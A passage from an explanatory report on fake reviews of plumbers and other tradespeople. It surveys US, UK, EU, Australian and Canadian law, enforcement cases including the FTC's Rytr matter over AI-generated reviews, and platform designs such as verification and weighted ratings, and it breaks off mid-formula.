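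| 465.7(b) | Claiming that a website shows most or all of its reviews while hiding negative ones | Nothing stated |
| 465.8 | Buying or selling fake followers, likes or views for commercial purposes | Knew or should have known they were fake |

A review is fake under section 465.2 if it misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the business, or what their experience was. The misrepresentation must be material, which in practice means it could affect a customer's choice. The rule doesn't mention AI. An invented review is equally illegal whether a language model or the owner wrote it.

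Some sections apply even to a business that claims not to have known. But to win a civil penalty, the government must show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances made this obvious. If it can't show this, a court could still order the business to stop.

The definitions are broad enough to count one self-employed plumber as a "business" and a star rating with no text as a review. Buying a review means giving anything of value for it, including a discount, a contest entry or another review, so two plumbers who trade reviews are buying them.

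Section 465.4 forbids a plumber from offering $20 off for a five-star review. It allows the same discount for a review of any kind, although Google's policy doesn't. The section also covers a plumber who pays for one-star reviews of a competitor, whereas section 465.2(b) covers only reviews of the buyer's own business.

Section 465.6 would apply to a plumber who runs a site with a name like "Best Plumbers in Dallas" and ranks his own firm first without saying that he owns the site. Section 465.8 matters less in the home trades because few people choose a plumber or locksmith by follower count.

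The ban on review suppression still lets a firm threaten to sue over a review if it has a real legal case. Section 465.7(b) covers reviews already submitted to a website, so it doesn't stop a plumber from asking only his happiest customers to post on Google. The Italian authority objected to this kind of selection in Trustpilot's tools.

### Three plumbers

If a plumber has a chatbot invent 14 customers and posts a five-star review from each, section 465.2(a) applies because he has created fake reviews. If a court treated each review as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $743,232. A chance of punishment of about 0.4% would then be enough to make cheating unprofitable, compared with about 6% in the earlier example. But courts must consider the offender's ability to pay, and few plumbers could pay that much.

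A second plumber takes a real customer's rambling message, has a chatbot tidy it up, and sends it back for the customer to post. The review isn't fake if the facts and the customer's opinion haven't changed. The plumber has a legal problem if the chatbot adds that he "arrived within 20 minutes" when he took three hours, or turns a lukewarm opinion into praise. The rule doesn't cover customers who decide on their own to use a chatbot, because it applies only to businesses, with a few exceptions.

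The plumber who pays a broker for reviews breaks section 465.2(b) if he should have known they were fake, and he could hardly deny that after ordering 20 from strangers. Requiring the reviews to be positive would also break section 465.4. The broker breaks section 465.2(a) by selling fake reviews. A plumber who hires a marketing agency to "improve his reviews" has a better defence, but it weakens once he receives praise from people he has never worked for.

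On a literal reading, the rule may not apply when a plumber's friend, who has never hired him, makes up a review as an unpaid favour. The plumber hasn't written or bought the review, and the provisions on insiders cover only managers, employees, agents and their spouses, parents, children and siblings. Section 5 probably would still apply. If the plumber has a chatbot write the review and the friend only pastes it in, the rule clearly applies, because the plumber has created a fake review.

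### Why platforms rarely answer for fake reviews

The rule exempts businesses "merely engaging in consumer review hosting" from its provisions on buying and procuring fake reviews. Google therefore has no duty under the rule to check that reviewers were customers, look for brokers or remove fakes, although some other countries impose such duties. The rule also allows Yelp's filter, provided the filter applies the same criteria to praise and complaints.

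Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms wider protection. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a fake review misleads a homeowner, the homeowner can sue whoever wrote it but generally not the site that displayed it. Section 230 also protects sites that remove material in good faith, so a plumber has little chance of winning a lawsuit over genuine reviews that a site removed.

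Locksmiths have challenged this protection twice in federal appeals courts and lost both times. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith from Washington State argued that the star ratings were Yelp's own statements because Yelp had turned users' opinions into a score. The court held that the score merely reflected what users had submitted.

In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), 14 locksmith companies accused Google, Microsoft and Yahoo of filling search results with scam locksmiths so that honest ones would have to buy advertising. They argued that the search engines had created false information themselves by converting a scammer's vague address or area code into a pin on a map. The court disagreed because the scammers had supplied the underlying information and the software treated everyone's information the same way. This makes it very hard for tradespeople to sue platforms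 over fake listings, even when the platforms choose how to display them.

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for its own deception. In 2016 another appeals court refused to apply it to LeadClick, an advertising network whose affiliates used fake news sites, because LeadClick had taken part in the deception. A lead seller that knowingly works with dishonest affiliates could also lose that protection. A platform that falsely claimed to have verified every reviewer would also be responsible for that claim.

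It is less clear how Section 230 applies when a platform's software writes something new. Google, for example, displays summaries of a business's reviews. If a language model summarized 40 fake reviews by writing that customers praise a locksmith's honesty, Google could argue that it only condensed what users submitted, and a customer could reply that no user wrote that sentence.

The FTC may also try to regulate platforms through their advertising. It already has a rule against impersonating businesses, which would apply to scammers who take over a real locksmith's name but probably not to those who invent one. In September 2026 the agency asked for public comment on whether to update that rule to cover advertising practices that help impersonators, according to Newsroom America. The proposal doesn't concern reviews, but it could affect local services advertising.

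### Cases before and after the rule

The FTC announced a case under Section 5 against Sitejabber, an American review platform, in November 2024, shortly after the rule took effect. Sitejabber had allegedly asked shoppers to rate businesses when they bought something, before their orders arrived, and then used the answers to raise the businesses' ratings and review counts. The shoppers were real, but they couldn't yet know whether the product was any good. The equivalent in home services would be asking customers to rate a plumber when they book.

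The FTC made its first known use of the rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that the companies' names are not public. The letter template gives an example of a company that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. It also includes instructions for recipients that belong to a "multi-office practice group", which suggests that some were medical, dental or legal practices.

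Recipients of the warning letters had five business days to explain how they would comply. The letters were not findings of guilt, but any recipient that continued would find it hard to deny knowing that the conduct was illegal, which would make a civil penalty easier to win.

In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed would make children taller. The complaint relied partly on the reviews rule, according to the FTC analysis. It alleged that employees and vendors wrote some of the reviews, and that customers got free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The settlement imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended most of it once the company and its two principals had paid $750,000, because they couldn't afford the rest (FTC). The FTC also alleged false health claims, so the $750,000 is a poor guide to what a company would pay for fake reviews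 alone.

The case against Premium Home Service, which the government filed the following month, is the first under the rule to concern home repairs. The FTC complaint has one count under the reviews rule and another under Section 5 for the same kind of conduct. Its most detailed examples of fake reviews are from December 2023 and January 2024, before the rule existed. A supposed customer named Lance Smith praised 29 of the company's invented electricians, and one reply thanked "James" for his review. The government can use those reviews under Section 5 but must prove later ones to win penalties under the rule. It alleges that the company kept faking reviews after learning of the FTC's investigation in February 2024.

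The rule also says nothing about invented businesses, which were the basis of the scheme. The government used three other laws for these:

- **Section 5** covers the claims that each firm was local and would send its own technician.
- **The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999** forbids obtaining people's bank or card details by deception. It allows penalties and refunds, so the government can seek both for some conduct from before October 2024.
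- **Illinois law** requires home repair firms to operate under their real or registered names. The complaint lists ten unregistered names, including "Brewer Plumbing and Rodding". A knowing violation is a misdemeanor, and a repeat offence is a felony.

The Illinois naming law may be the simplest to enforce, because investigators only have to look for the name in the state's register. They don't have to establish whether a customer was real or a repair was good. Illinois is asking for $50,000 for each deceptive act and another $50,000 for each one committed with intent to defraud.

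Minnesota sued the company separately the same day under state consumer laws. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026) alleges that the company posed as hundreds of local businesses in Minnesota and that some of the workers it sent were unlicensed. State cases like this don't depend on when the federal rule took effect.

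Later federal cases have included fake reviews among broader allegations. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics Corporation at the agency's request (FTC (2026)). The Ohio company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* (2026) reports allegations that the company charged $1,499 to $20,000 for services it often never delivered, and that it posted fake reviews. Smalley (2026) reports that it allegedly took at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026. The rule could apply only to fake reviews from the last 21 months of that period.

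In November 2026 the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had suppressed negative reviews (Newsroom America). The settlement also covered broken shipping promises and misleading statements about its supply chains, so the share of the money that relates to reviews can't be determined.

This is little enforcement for a country with hundreds of thousands of tradespeople. In May 2026, nineteen months after the rule took effect, the National Law Review reported only the ten warning letters and the TruHeight and Premium Home Service cases. The FTC also tends to pursue large schemes, which makes sense given its limited staff, so a plumber with 14 fake reviews has little to fear from it.

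Honest competitors can't enforce the rule themselves, because the FTC Act doesn't let private parties sue. They can sue under other false advertising laws, but a lawsuit may cost more than the lost jobs were worth. The National Law Review mentions class actions over similar conduct under state law in Florida, California and Illinois, as well as complaints to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

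### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with more than 40 functions, such as drafting emails and advertisements. From April 2021, it included a "Testimonial & Review" function. A subscriber chose a tone, typed a few words and got a finished review to copy. Unlimited use cost $29 a month. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of violating Section 5, and Rytr agreed to settle.

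The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who typed only "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair". The tool added that the price was fair, that the roofers had handled the insurance paperwork, and that they had carefully surveyed the property.

Twenty-four subscribers each generated over 10,000 reviews, and one of the most prolific generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated hundreds for named garage door companies in cities from Seattle to Port St. Lucie, Florida. Even if the subscriber with the moving reviews had paid $29 a month for three years, each review would have cost about 1.3 cents.

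The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, under a doctrine that goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that supplied shops with clothes falsely labelled as wool. It also alleged that offering the tool was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers couldn't avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

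The settlement became final in December 2024, with two of the five commissioners dissenting. It banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or advertised for generating reviews. A year later, one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman of the FTC, and its two remaining commissioners voted 2–0 to cancel the order (FTC). The agency announced its ten warning letters the same day (DLA Piper, *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order*, 2025).

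The case for holding Rytr responsible begins with what the tool did. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, stressed that users could get a review without entering anything about their experience. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that such a service would likely be used to mass-produce misleading reviews. In its replies to critics, the FTC (2024) emphasised how little users had to type and how many reviews some had generated, but added that the order did not mean that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law.

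Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, answered that Rytr's tool had honest uses, since a customer could correct its draft. He argued that under the commission's theory, makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable, because people can write lies with them. He compared Rytr with the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as illegal merely because some owners copied television programmes unlawfully. He also warned that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatens free speech.

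The comparison with a pencil is weak, because a pencil doesn't add insurance paperwork that the writer never mentioned. A customer who deleted every invented detail from the roofing review would have very little left. But any general chatbot also invents details when asked for a review without being given facts, so it is difficult to explain why Rytr should be liable and the maker of ChatGPT, which Lambency's staff used, should not. The FTC distinguished Rytr because it had a function specifically for reviews, which is a reasonable place to draw a line but would not stop much fraud.

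Ferguson's strongest point is that the commission didn't identify any published review that Rytr had written. There is some reason to think that many were never posted, since posting 83,000 reviews at the Singapore price of S$5 each would cost S$415,000. Someone may have been filling websites with text, or generating many versions and keeping a few. Still, it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate that many reviews of movers.

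Both sides accept that a toolmaker can sometimes be liable. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the case if the tool had no real use except deception, and that a company breaks the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* applies this test and concludes that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew anyone was publishing the reviews. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether usage records like these give a company reason to know that a customer will deceive people. A complaint limited to the heaviest users and what Rytr knew about them might have survived.

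The 2025 order is less convincing about the tool's honest uses. It cites the complaint to show that the tool could produce an editable first draft, but the cited paragraph describes only "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" that take little effort. The order also relies on a White House plan that told the FTC to reconsider decisions that burden AI innovation. No court ruled on either version of the argument, so a future commission could try again.

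The reviews rule probably doesn't settle the question either. It forbids businesses to create or sell fake reviews, but defines a review as something a real or supposed customer submitted and a website published. Text that exists only in a Rytr account doesn't meet that definition. The rule would clearly cover a broker such as Tung, who sold posted reviews.

In 2024, the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC for a more practical remedy, which was to have Rytr restrict its output when a user was clearly generating reviews in bulk. The commission declined, preferring its ban on dedicated review tools. A volume limit would have stopped the subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews of movers while still allowing a customer to get help with one review of a roofer.

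## What have regulators outside the United States done?

Since April 2025, Britain has required anyone who publishes reviews, including platforms, to take steps to keep fakes out. American law, by contrast, penalizes businesses that buy fake reviews and brokers who sell them, but requires almost nothing of the platforms that display them. Britain's national consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can now also fine offenders without going to court, although by mid-October 2026 it had not fined anybody over reviews.

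### What British law forbids

The ban takes up one paragraph of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in a list of practices that count as unfair in all circumstances. The CMA therefore doesn't have to show that a fake review changed anybody's decision. Since April 6, 2025, the paragraph has forbidden:

- submitting a fake review, or commissioning someone else to write or submit one
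- doing the same with a review that hides the fact that somebody paid or rewarded the reviewer
- publishing reviews, or information drawn from them such as star ratings, in a misleading way
- publishing them without taking "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent and remove fakes
- offering businesses a service that does any of the first three things or helps them to do so

A review is fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience and doesn't. The Act defines writing as creating "by any means", so it covers fake reviews generated by chatbots as well as those made up by people.

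The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Fake reviews* (2025), gives details, some of which differ from the American rule. A plumber may reward customers for honest reviews as long as readers can see that there was a reward. A prize draw probably doesn't count as a reward, whereas the American rule treats a contest entry as payment. Asking an employee to write a review can count as commissioning one even if the employee isn't paid for it.

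The guidance also treats encouraging only satisfied customers to leave reviews as a misleading way of publishing reviews, although the American rule allows it. The guidance therefore clearly applies to a plumber who collects reviews this way for his own website. It applies less clearly if he sends his happiest customers to Google, because Google is then the publisher.

The duty on publishers has no equivalent in the American rule. At a minimum, the CMA expects a publisher to post a policy against fake reviews, assess the risk that they will appear, look for them, investigate suspicious ones, punish those responsible and check regularly whether these measures work. How much more a publisher must do depends on the risk. A plumber who publishes his own customers' reviews can compare them with his job records, so he needs to do less than a site that publishes strangers' reviews of other businesses.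 Being small or short of staff does not excuse a publisher from these duties. Even a plumber who only displays his Google rating on his website should satisfy himself that Google's checks are adequate.

The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, but not to stop them all. A fake review on a site therefore suggests a failing without proving one. The guidance mentions accepting reviews only from people who can be shown to have used the service, but doesn't require it. It also warns that deleting an honest complaint may mislead people as much as publishing fake praise, so a platform that tried to comply by deleting every doubtful review could break the law.

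The maximum fine is 10% of a company's global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, according to Herrington Carmichael's *Fake reviews and drip pricing*. The £300,000 figure matters more in the trades. A plumber with a turnover of £225,000 could in theory be fined £300,000 rather than £22,500. If 14 fake reviews would earn him an extra £2,400 a year in profit, roughly the earlier American estimate, a 0.8% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset the gain.

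A one-man firm is very unlikely to receive a fine that size, and none of the 20 consumer investigations the CMA has opened under its new powers seems to involve a tradesperson. Local Trading Standards services are more likely to deal with a plumber who works alone, and they have to ask a court to impose a fine.

### Google's promises

The CMA got its most important result on local reviews, a set of binding promises from Google, under the older law. According to its case page, *Online reviews*, the CMA began examining review sites in May 2020. In June 2021 it opened formal cases against Google and Amazon, which it suspected of doing too little to catch fake reviews. Google signed its promises, called undertakings, on December 19, 2024. Amazon signed its own in May 2025, but those concern products.

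Google's undertakings cover British businesses on Search and Maps. The CMA lists three penalties for a business that uses fake reviews to raise its rating. Google puts a prominent warning beside the overall score on the business's profile and stops the profile from receiving new reviews. If the business does this repeatedly, Google deletes all its reviews for six months or more. *Fake reviews*, an account of the undertakings by the law firm Linklaters, describes this last penalty as removing access to the reviews and adds that penalties last at least 30 days at first, rising to 60 and then 180.

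Google also promised to ban people who repeatedly post fake reviews of British businesses, wherever they live. It must let users report a business that offers rewards for positive reviews, including offers made in person, and give Trading Standards officers a priority channel for their reports. Google must assess its risks every year, appoint a compliance officer and report to the CMA for three years.

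These penalties hurt established firms most and, like Yelp's alerts, mean little to someone who has invented a locksmith business. A plumber with 200 genuine reviews who is repeatedly caught with fakes would lose all his reviews for six months, which could be disastrous. A plumber caught for the first time with 14 fakes would lose those and carry a warning for about a month, which is unpleasant but probably bearable if most of his calls come from repeat customers.

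Google might also penalise an innocent firm for fake reviews that a rival bought. According to Travers Smith's *Fake reviews*, Google need not penalise a first-time offender immediately, and it can hold off for a limited time if the business appeals. It must penalise later offences at once, even during an appeal. An attacker who got a rival penalised once could therefore do more damage the second time. The threshold for penalties is secret, which makes it harder for brokers to stay just below it but also leaves honest firms unsure what would trigger a penalty.

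Google was using warnings before it signed the undertakings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Fake Review Notice On Business Profile* (2024) reproduced one, spotted by Mike Blumenthal, which told readers that Google had recently removed suspected fake reviews. The article also described a check of close to 100 other profiles, which found no more warnings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Google was also emailing businesses whose fake or rewarded reviews it had removed, warning that further ones could lead to restrictions. Neither Google nor the CMA seems to have published how many British businesses have been penalised, so it is hard to judge how much the undertakings have changed.

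### A sweep and five investigations

The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust to the new law before enforcing it. It then checked the websites of more than 100 businesses that publish reviews for a policy against fake reviews and an explanation of how they treated reviews written in return for a reward. The CMA's *Online consumer reviews* (2025) reports that 54 of them might be falling short, because they had no such policy or had one that was unclear, incomplete or hard to find. The CMA wrote to all 54. About 90% made changes, and 75% said they understood the rules better.

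The sweep was an inexpensive way to get a good response, but it checked only what businesses had written on their websites. A platform with an excellent policy can still have thousands of fake reviews, so the results give little indication of how many British reviews are fake.

In March 2026 the CMA opened its first investigations of reviews under the new powers. CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* gives the suspected conduct in each case:

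| Business | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader (car sales) and Feefo (which moderates its reviews) | Whether some one-star reviews were left off Autotrader's site and out of its star ratings |
| Dignity (funerals) | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Just Eat (food delivery) | Whether its rating system inflated the stars of some restaurants and grocers |
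| Pasta Evangelists (food) | Whether it offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps |

Dignity is the closest of the five to home services. Families choose a local crematorium, usually with little experience or time. They would find reviews by staff particularly hard to recognise, since employees can describe the building and service accurately. Dignity runs 46 crematoria and reported a turnover of £326.3 million, so the largest possible fine would be about £33 million. The CMA's case page, *Dignity* (2026), says readers should not assume that the company has broken the law.

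The CMA had promised an update in September. On October 14, 2026, Emma Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five investigations were continuing and that the next update would come "in the coming months" (Cochrane, 2026). An open investigation is not a finding of infringement, and the CMA can close a case without accusing the company of one.

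The CMA's new powers have produced results faster in pricing cases than in review cases. The CMA opened eight investigations into online pricing in November 2025 and had settled seven by October 2026, by which time its fines under the new regime had passed £11.8 million. The review cases started four months later, which explains part of the difference. They may also be harder to prove, because an investigator can find a hidden delivery charge by filling an online basket, but needs internal messages or witnesses to show that managers told staff to write reviews.

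### Sites that recommend tradespeople

The CMA has also advised the sites that many British homeowners use to find a builder or plumber. Its advice, *Improving Trader Recommendation Platforms* (2024), applies to any site that helps people find a trader and gives the impression that its traders are good, reliable or suitable. Travers Smith counts Checkatrade, Rated People, MyBuilder and Google among these sites. The advice does not cover sites that only list traders or publish reviews, though other consumer law still applies to them.

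The advice cites government research suggesting that up to 775,500 households a year suffer from bad home improvement or repair work, with an average loss of £1,805, or £1.4 billion in total. These figures cover all such work, including jobs found through a neighbour, and don't show how much of the loss fake reviews cause. The advice also reports more than 2,100 complaints in eight months of 2021 about traders who used these sites, but the biggest sites would attract many complaints even if their traders were no worse than others.

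Under the advice, sites should describe their checks truthfully, vet traders properly, run a clear complaints process, monitor traders and expel bad ones. They should also handle reviews fairly. For example, reviews written in return for a reward should not count towards a trader's rating, and sites should disclose their commercial relationships with the traders they list. Any label identifying a reviewer as a verified customer must be correct.

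The CMA also objects to sites that accept reviews only from customers who have paid the trader. Somebody who refuses to pay for a botched boiler repair should be able to warn others. The objection limits how far a British site can rely on payment as proof that a job took place.

In May 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote to several trader recommendation sites, which it didn't name. Lewis Silkin's *CMA puts trader recommendation platforms on notice* (2026) describes four problems, none of which involved fake reviews. Some sites made claims about their traders that they couldn't support, some let their checks go out of date, some had no clear route for complaints, and some had no adequate way of dealing with bad traders. A site that checked a gas engineer's registration once, years ago, could be recommending somebody who has since lost it.

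A site that is strict with its paying traders also runs a legal risk. Travers Smith explains that English courts expect a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly and rationally. A plumber expelled for fake reviews could therefore sue the site, arguing that the evidence was too weak. The CMA's expectations would help the site defend itself, but the court would not have to agree with the CMA about what is fair.

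### The European Union's disclosure rule

European Union law puts more emphasis on disclosure. Under a directive that took effect in May 2022, a business that gives consumers access to reviews must say whether and how it ensures that they come from people who bought or used the product. Products include services, so this covers reviews of plumbers. The business doesn't have to check reviews, but if it claims that they come from real customers, it must have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to verify that. The directive also bans fake reviews and paying others to write them.

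A site can therefore comply with the disclosure rule by stating that it doesn't check its reviewers. That disclosure probably does little for homeowners, since few people read a site's explanation of its reviews before calling a plumber. The rule has more effect on sites that advertise their checks. The Italian authority's case against Trustpilot, for instance, relied partly on reviews the company had labelled as verified.

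National authorities enforce these rules. When several of them act together against an infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, a much smaller base than the global turnover that Britain uses.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces where consumers can conclude contracts with traders to collect each trader's name, address, identification and payment account, which could help against invented firms. The duty probably doesn't cover sites that only introduce consumers to traders, which would leave out Google Maps and many lead sellers.

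The European Commission planned to propose a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, in late 2026. Its 2025 consultation focused on manipulative website design, addictive features, subscriptions and influencer marketing rather than new duties for review sites.

### Australia and Canada

Australian consumer law bans false testimonials, and several cases have involved businesses that work in people's homes. In 2011 a removals firm, Citymove, paid A$6,600 over a made-up testimonial. In 2015 a court fined the franchisor of Electrodry, a carpet cleaning chain, A$215,000 for posting fake reviews and encouraging its franchisees to do the same.

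The case against ServiceSeeking is more instructive because the platform itself produced the misleading reviews. Customers used the site to post jobs such as cleaning, gardening and building, and businesses sent them quotes. From 2016 to 2018 it had a feature called Fast Feedback, which worked like this:

1. After a job, the business wrote a review of its own work and gave itself a rating.
2. ServiceSeeking emailed the draft to the customer.
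3. If the customer didn't respond within three days, the site published the review as though the customer had written it.

ServiceSeeking published about 17,000 reviews by treating customers' silence as approval. It admitted breaking the law, and in 2020 Australia's Federal Court ordered it to pay A$600,000, or about A$35 a review. Many of the reviewed jobs presumably took place, so requiring proof of the job would not have solved the problem. A platform that had a chatbot draft each review and published it unless the customer objected would be making the same mistake.

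Canada's best-known case involved the telephone company Bell, which agreed in 2015 to pay a C$1.25 million penalty after employees posted favourable reviews of its apps without saying who they worked for. The CMA suspects Dignity of similar conduct. No comparable Canadian case about plumbers, movers or cleaners seems to be public. Since June 2025, private parties have been able to ask Canada's Competition Tribunal for permission to bring misleading advertising cases. An honest plumber could in theory use this against a rival who buys reviews, although the cost would deter most.

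### Reaching an anonymous seller abroad

The four approaches differ most in what they can do about a seller who has no known name and lives in another country:

| Approach | Where it applies | Effect on an anonymous foreign seller |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the business that buys reviews | United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Singapore | None directly, but may put off local buyers |
| Punish the broker | United States, Britain, Singapore | None unless investigators can identify the seller and a court can reach them |
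| Make the platform act | Britain | Platform can delete the reviews and close the accounts |
| Make the platform explain its checks | The EU | None |

*Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, by the consumer group Which?, found British reviews on sale for as little as £4. One supplier, Xealme, added 19 reviews within a week to the Google profile of Gold Lion Labs, a business Which? had invented. Another, AccFarm, told Which? that none of its clients had had any trouble in eight years. AccFarm had an interest in saying so, but the low price also suggests that sellers don't see much risk.

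Punishing buyers of fake reviews can still hurt foreign sellers by scaring off their customers. It works best when the buyer is a real local firm with a reputation to protect, as in the Singapore cases. It doesn't work on someone who invents locksmith businesses, because that buyer is as hard to find as the seller. It also doesn't help a mover when an extortionist threatens to post one-star reviews, since there may be no buyer.

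A duty on platforms covers all of these cases. Google can close a reviewer's account in Dhaka as easily as one in Leeds, without knowing the owner's real name. The British ban on helping brokers also applies to the sites where they find customers and reviewers. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a social media site that knows people are using it to sell fake reviews and lets them continue. The administrator of a review-trading group may be impossible to trace, but Facebook has offices and income in Britain.

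Closing accounts only raises a fake-review seller's costs, and outsiders can't easily check a platform's work because nobody knows how many fakes remain. A fine of up to 10% of global turnover would matter even to Google's parent company, for which it could reach tens of billions of dollars. The CMA would first have to show that the company's steps were not reasonable and proportionate, and no British decision has yet settled what that means for a site that hosts reviews by the public. The five open investigations may not settle it either, because they concern hidden complaints, inflated averages, staff reviews and undisclosed discounts, not whether a platform did enough to keep out reviews bought from a broker.

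## Which platform designs resist fake reviews and listings?

A platform that can't recognise a fake review can still make one hard to produce. The designs that best resist fakes require at least one thing that generative AI can't supply, whether a finished repair, a real person willing to vouch for it, a state licence, or money that the owner stands to lose. Generative AI can supply the text of a review, a photograph of a new boiler and perhaps the voice that answers the phone. Most of the evidence comes from hotels, online shops and individual cases, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of open and verified reviews for plumbers or locksmiths.

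### Proof that a job took place

The best comparison of open reviewing with reviewing limited to paying guests is still the hotel study by Mayzlin and colleagues. Hotels with more reason to fake reviews had better reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, than on Expedia, where only paying guests could.

A local services platform could ask reviewers for an invoice, a booking or a payment, and some of these cost much more to fake than others. A fake invoice costs almost nothing, since a plumber can write one for a job that never happened. A fake booking through a lead seller costs the plumber the price of the lead. At HomeAdvisor's old average of $30 per lead, 14 invented customers would cost $420, compared with about $54 for 14 reviews at the Singapore price. A fake payment through the platform might cost about the same as a lead. If the platform keeps 15% of an invented $200 repair,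 a friend can pay by card and the plumber can refund the friend in cash, so together they lose only the $30 fee.

Even $420 is much less than the $3,150 in yearly profit that the earlier example attributed to those reviews. But 14 card payments require cardholders whose names and addresses an investigator can check, and AI doesn't make those cardholders any cheaper to recruit. Determined sellers on Amazon still recruit people who really buy the product. Faking a repair is easier, since the plumber has nothing to ship.

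Google used to run a version of this design, putting a "Google verified" label on reviews by customers who had booked through Local Services but not on other reviews. On July 11, 2025, Google moved these reviews into ordinary Business Profiles, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Service Ads Reviews Now Managed By Business Profiles* (2025). Google now applies the same rules to them as to any other Maps review, and its current instructions don't mention the label. A plumber who pays for Google's leads has therefore lost a way to show that some of his reviews came from customers Google had sent him.

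Thumbtack still marks some reviews as "Verified", but makes an exception for newcomers. Professionals can collect up to 10 reviews from earlier clients through a personal link, and Thumbtack tells them that the clients won't need to sign up for anything. This is fair to a plumber with 20 years of happy customers, who shouldn't have to start from nothing, but it also lets a firm with no customers start with 10 glowing reviews from friends.

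Strict verification excludes customers who found their plumber elsewhere or paid cash. Requiring payment also prevents reviews from people who refused to pay for bad work, an objection the CMA has raised. Accepting a booking as evidence lets those people leave reviews, but the booking must still be made on the platform.

### Proof that reviewers are different people

Checking the reviewer's identity is cheaper than checking the job. Checkatrade's confirmation by text or phone call would stop an owner from posting 14 reviews alone in one evening, but it would not stop a broker like Tung, who recruited real people with real phones.

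A platform could ask for a passport or driving licence instead. A paid reviewer would then risk a permanent ban that a new account couldn't get around, and would presumably charge more than S$5. There seem to be no public figures on how much more. Strict checks would also drive away honest reviewers, including some who are nervous about criticising someone who knows where they live. Keeping their names from the business would help with that fear.

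A platform can also give more weight to reviewers with a long history, much as Yelp's software does when it decides which reviews to recommend. For example, a review from an established account might count in full and one from a new account as a tenth. The plumber has ten genuine reviews averaging 3.8. If six are from new accounts and both groups of customers gave the same average, his reviews have a total weight of 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. By the earlier formula, he needs fakes with a total weight of 4.6 × 1.4 = 6.44 to reach 4.5 stars. That takes 65 new accounts instead of 14, but only seven established ones.

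Giving more weight to reviews from accounts with a longer history stops an owner who relies on relatives with new accounts, but it halves the work for a fake-review broker who keeps old ones. It also reduces the weight of reviews from most of a plumber's real customers, who seldom have much review history.

### Checks on the business

Platforms can check a licence against a public register, and Google asks for more in some trades. In early 2026, Google's *Business screening and verification requirements* required American plumbers, locksmiths and movers who advertised through Local Services Ads to have a state licence and liability insurance. Locksmiths and garage door firms also needed background checks on the workers they sent out, plus Google's Advanced Verification. The whole process took three to four weeks on average.

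There is some evidence that verification checks keep people out. Most of San Diego's plumbing listings disappeared when Google introduced advanced verification there, although nobody knows how many were fake. But customers seem to get little from seeing the result of a check. On the platform Farronato and colleagues studied, displaying a verified licence hardly changed who got hired. Licence checks are therefore more useful for deciding who can join a platform than as a badge shown to customers.

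Google has been relaxing its checks on local businesses. Google (2025) announced a single "Google Verified" badge to replace four separate programmes, including one called "License Verified by Google". The badge appears with details of the checks a business has passed. In August 2026 Google began switching American plumbers, electricians, cleaners, movers and other advertisers to a new advertising system. Google's *Local Services Ads transition to Performance Max campaigns with pay-per-lead goals* says their badge will carry over and that "insurance and license reverification are no longer required". A plumber whose licence lapses next year might therefore keep the badge. The same page says that eligible businesses can display it after passing business registration and representative checks. These are weaker evidence than a licence because almost anybody can register a company.

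Letting firms advertise without a minimum number of reviews may reduce fraud. Google used to require three reviews for plumbers, locksmiths and movers, and five for house cleaners and roofers, which gave new firms without customers a reason to invent their first few. 99 Calls' *LSA Update* (2026) reports that Google dropped this requirement in February 2026, although Google's list of requirements still showed it for a while afterwards.

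A scammer can get past a licence check by borrowing a real firm's identity, as Google alleges in the Asayag case. A locksmith's licence number on a public register doesn't prove that the applicant is that locksmith. Licensed plumbers can also buy reviews. Licence checks are no use in unlicensed trades, and many American states don't license locksmiths, while very few places license house cleaners. Platforms can require insurance in these trades too, but the premium costs a part-time cleaner proportionally more than a large firm.

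### A rating that starts from a prior average

A platform can also make a burst of fakes less effective by changing how it calculates the score. Instead of taking the plain average, it can treat every firm as if it already had *k* reviews with an average of *m*, where *m* is typical for the trade. A firm with *n* reviews averaging *r* then scores

(*km* + *nr*) / (*k* + *n*)

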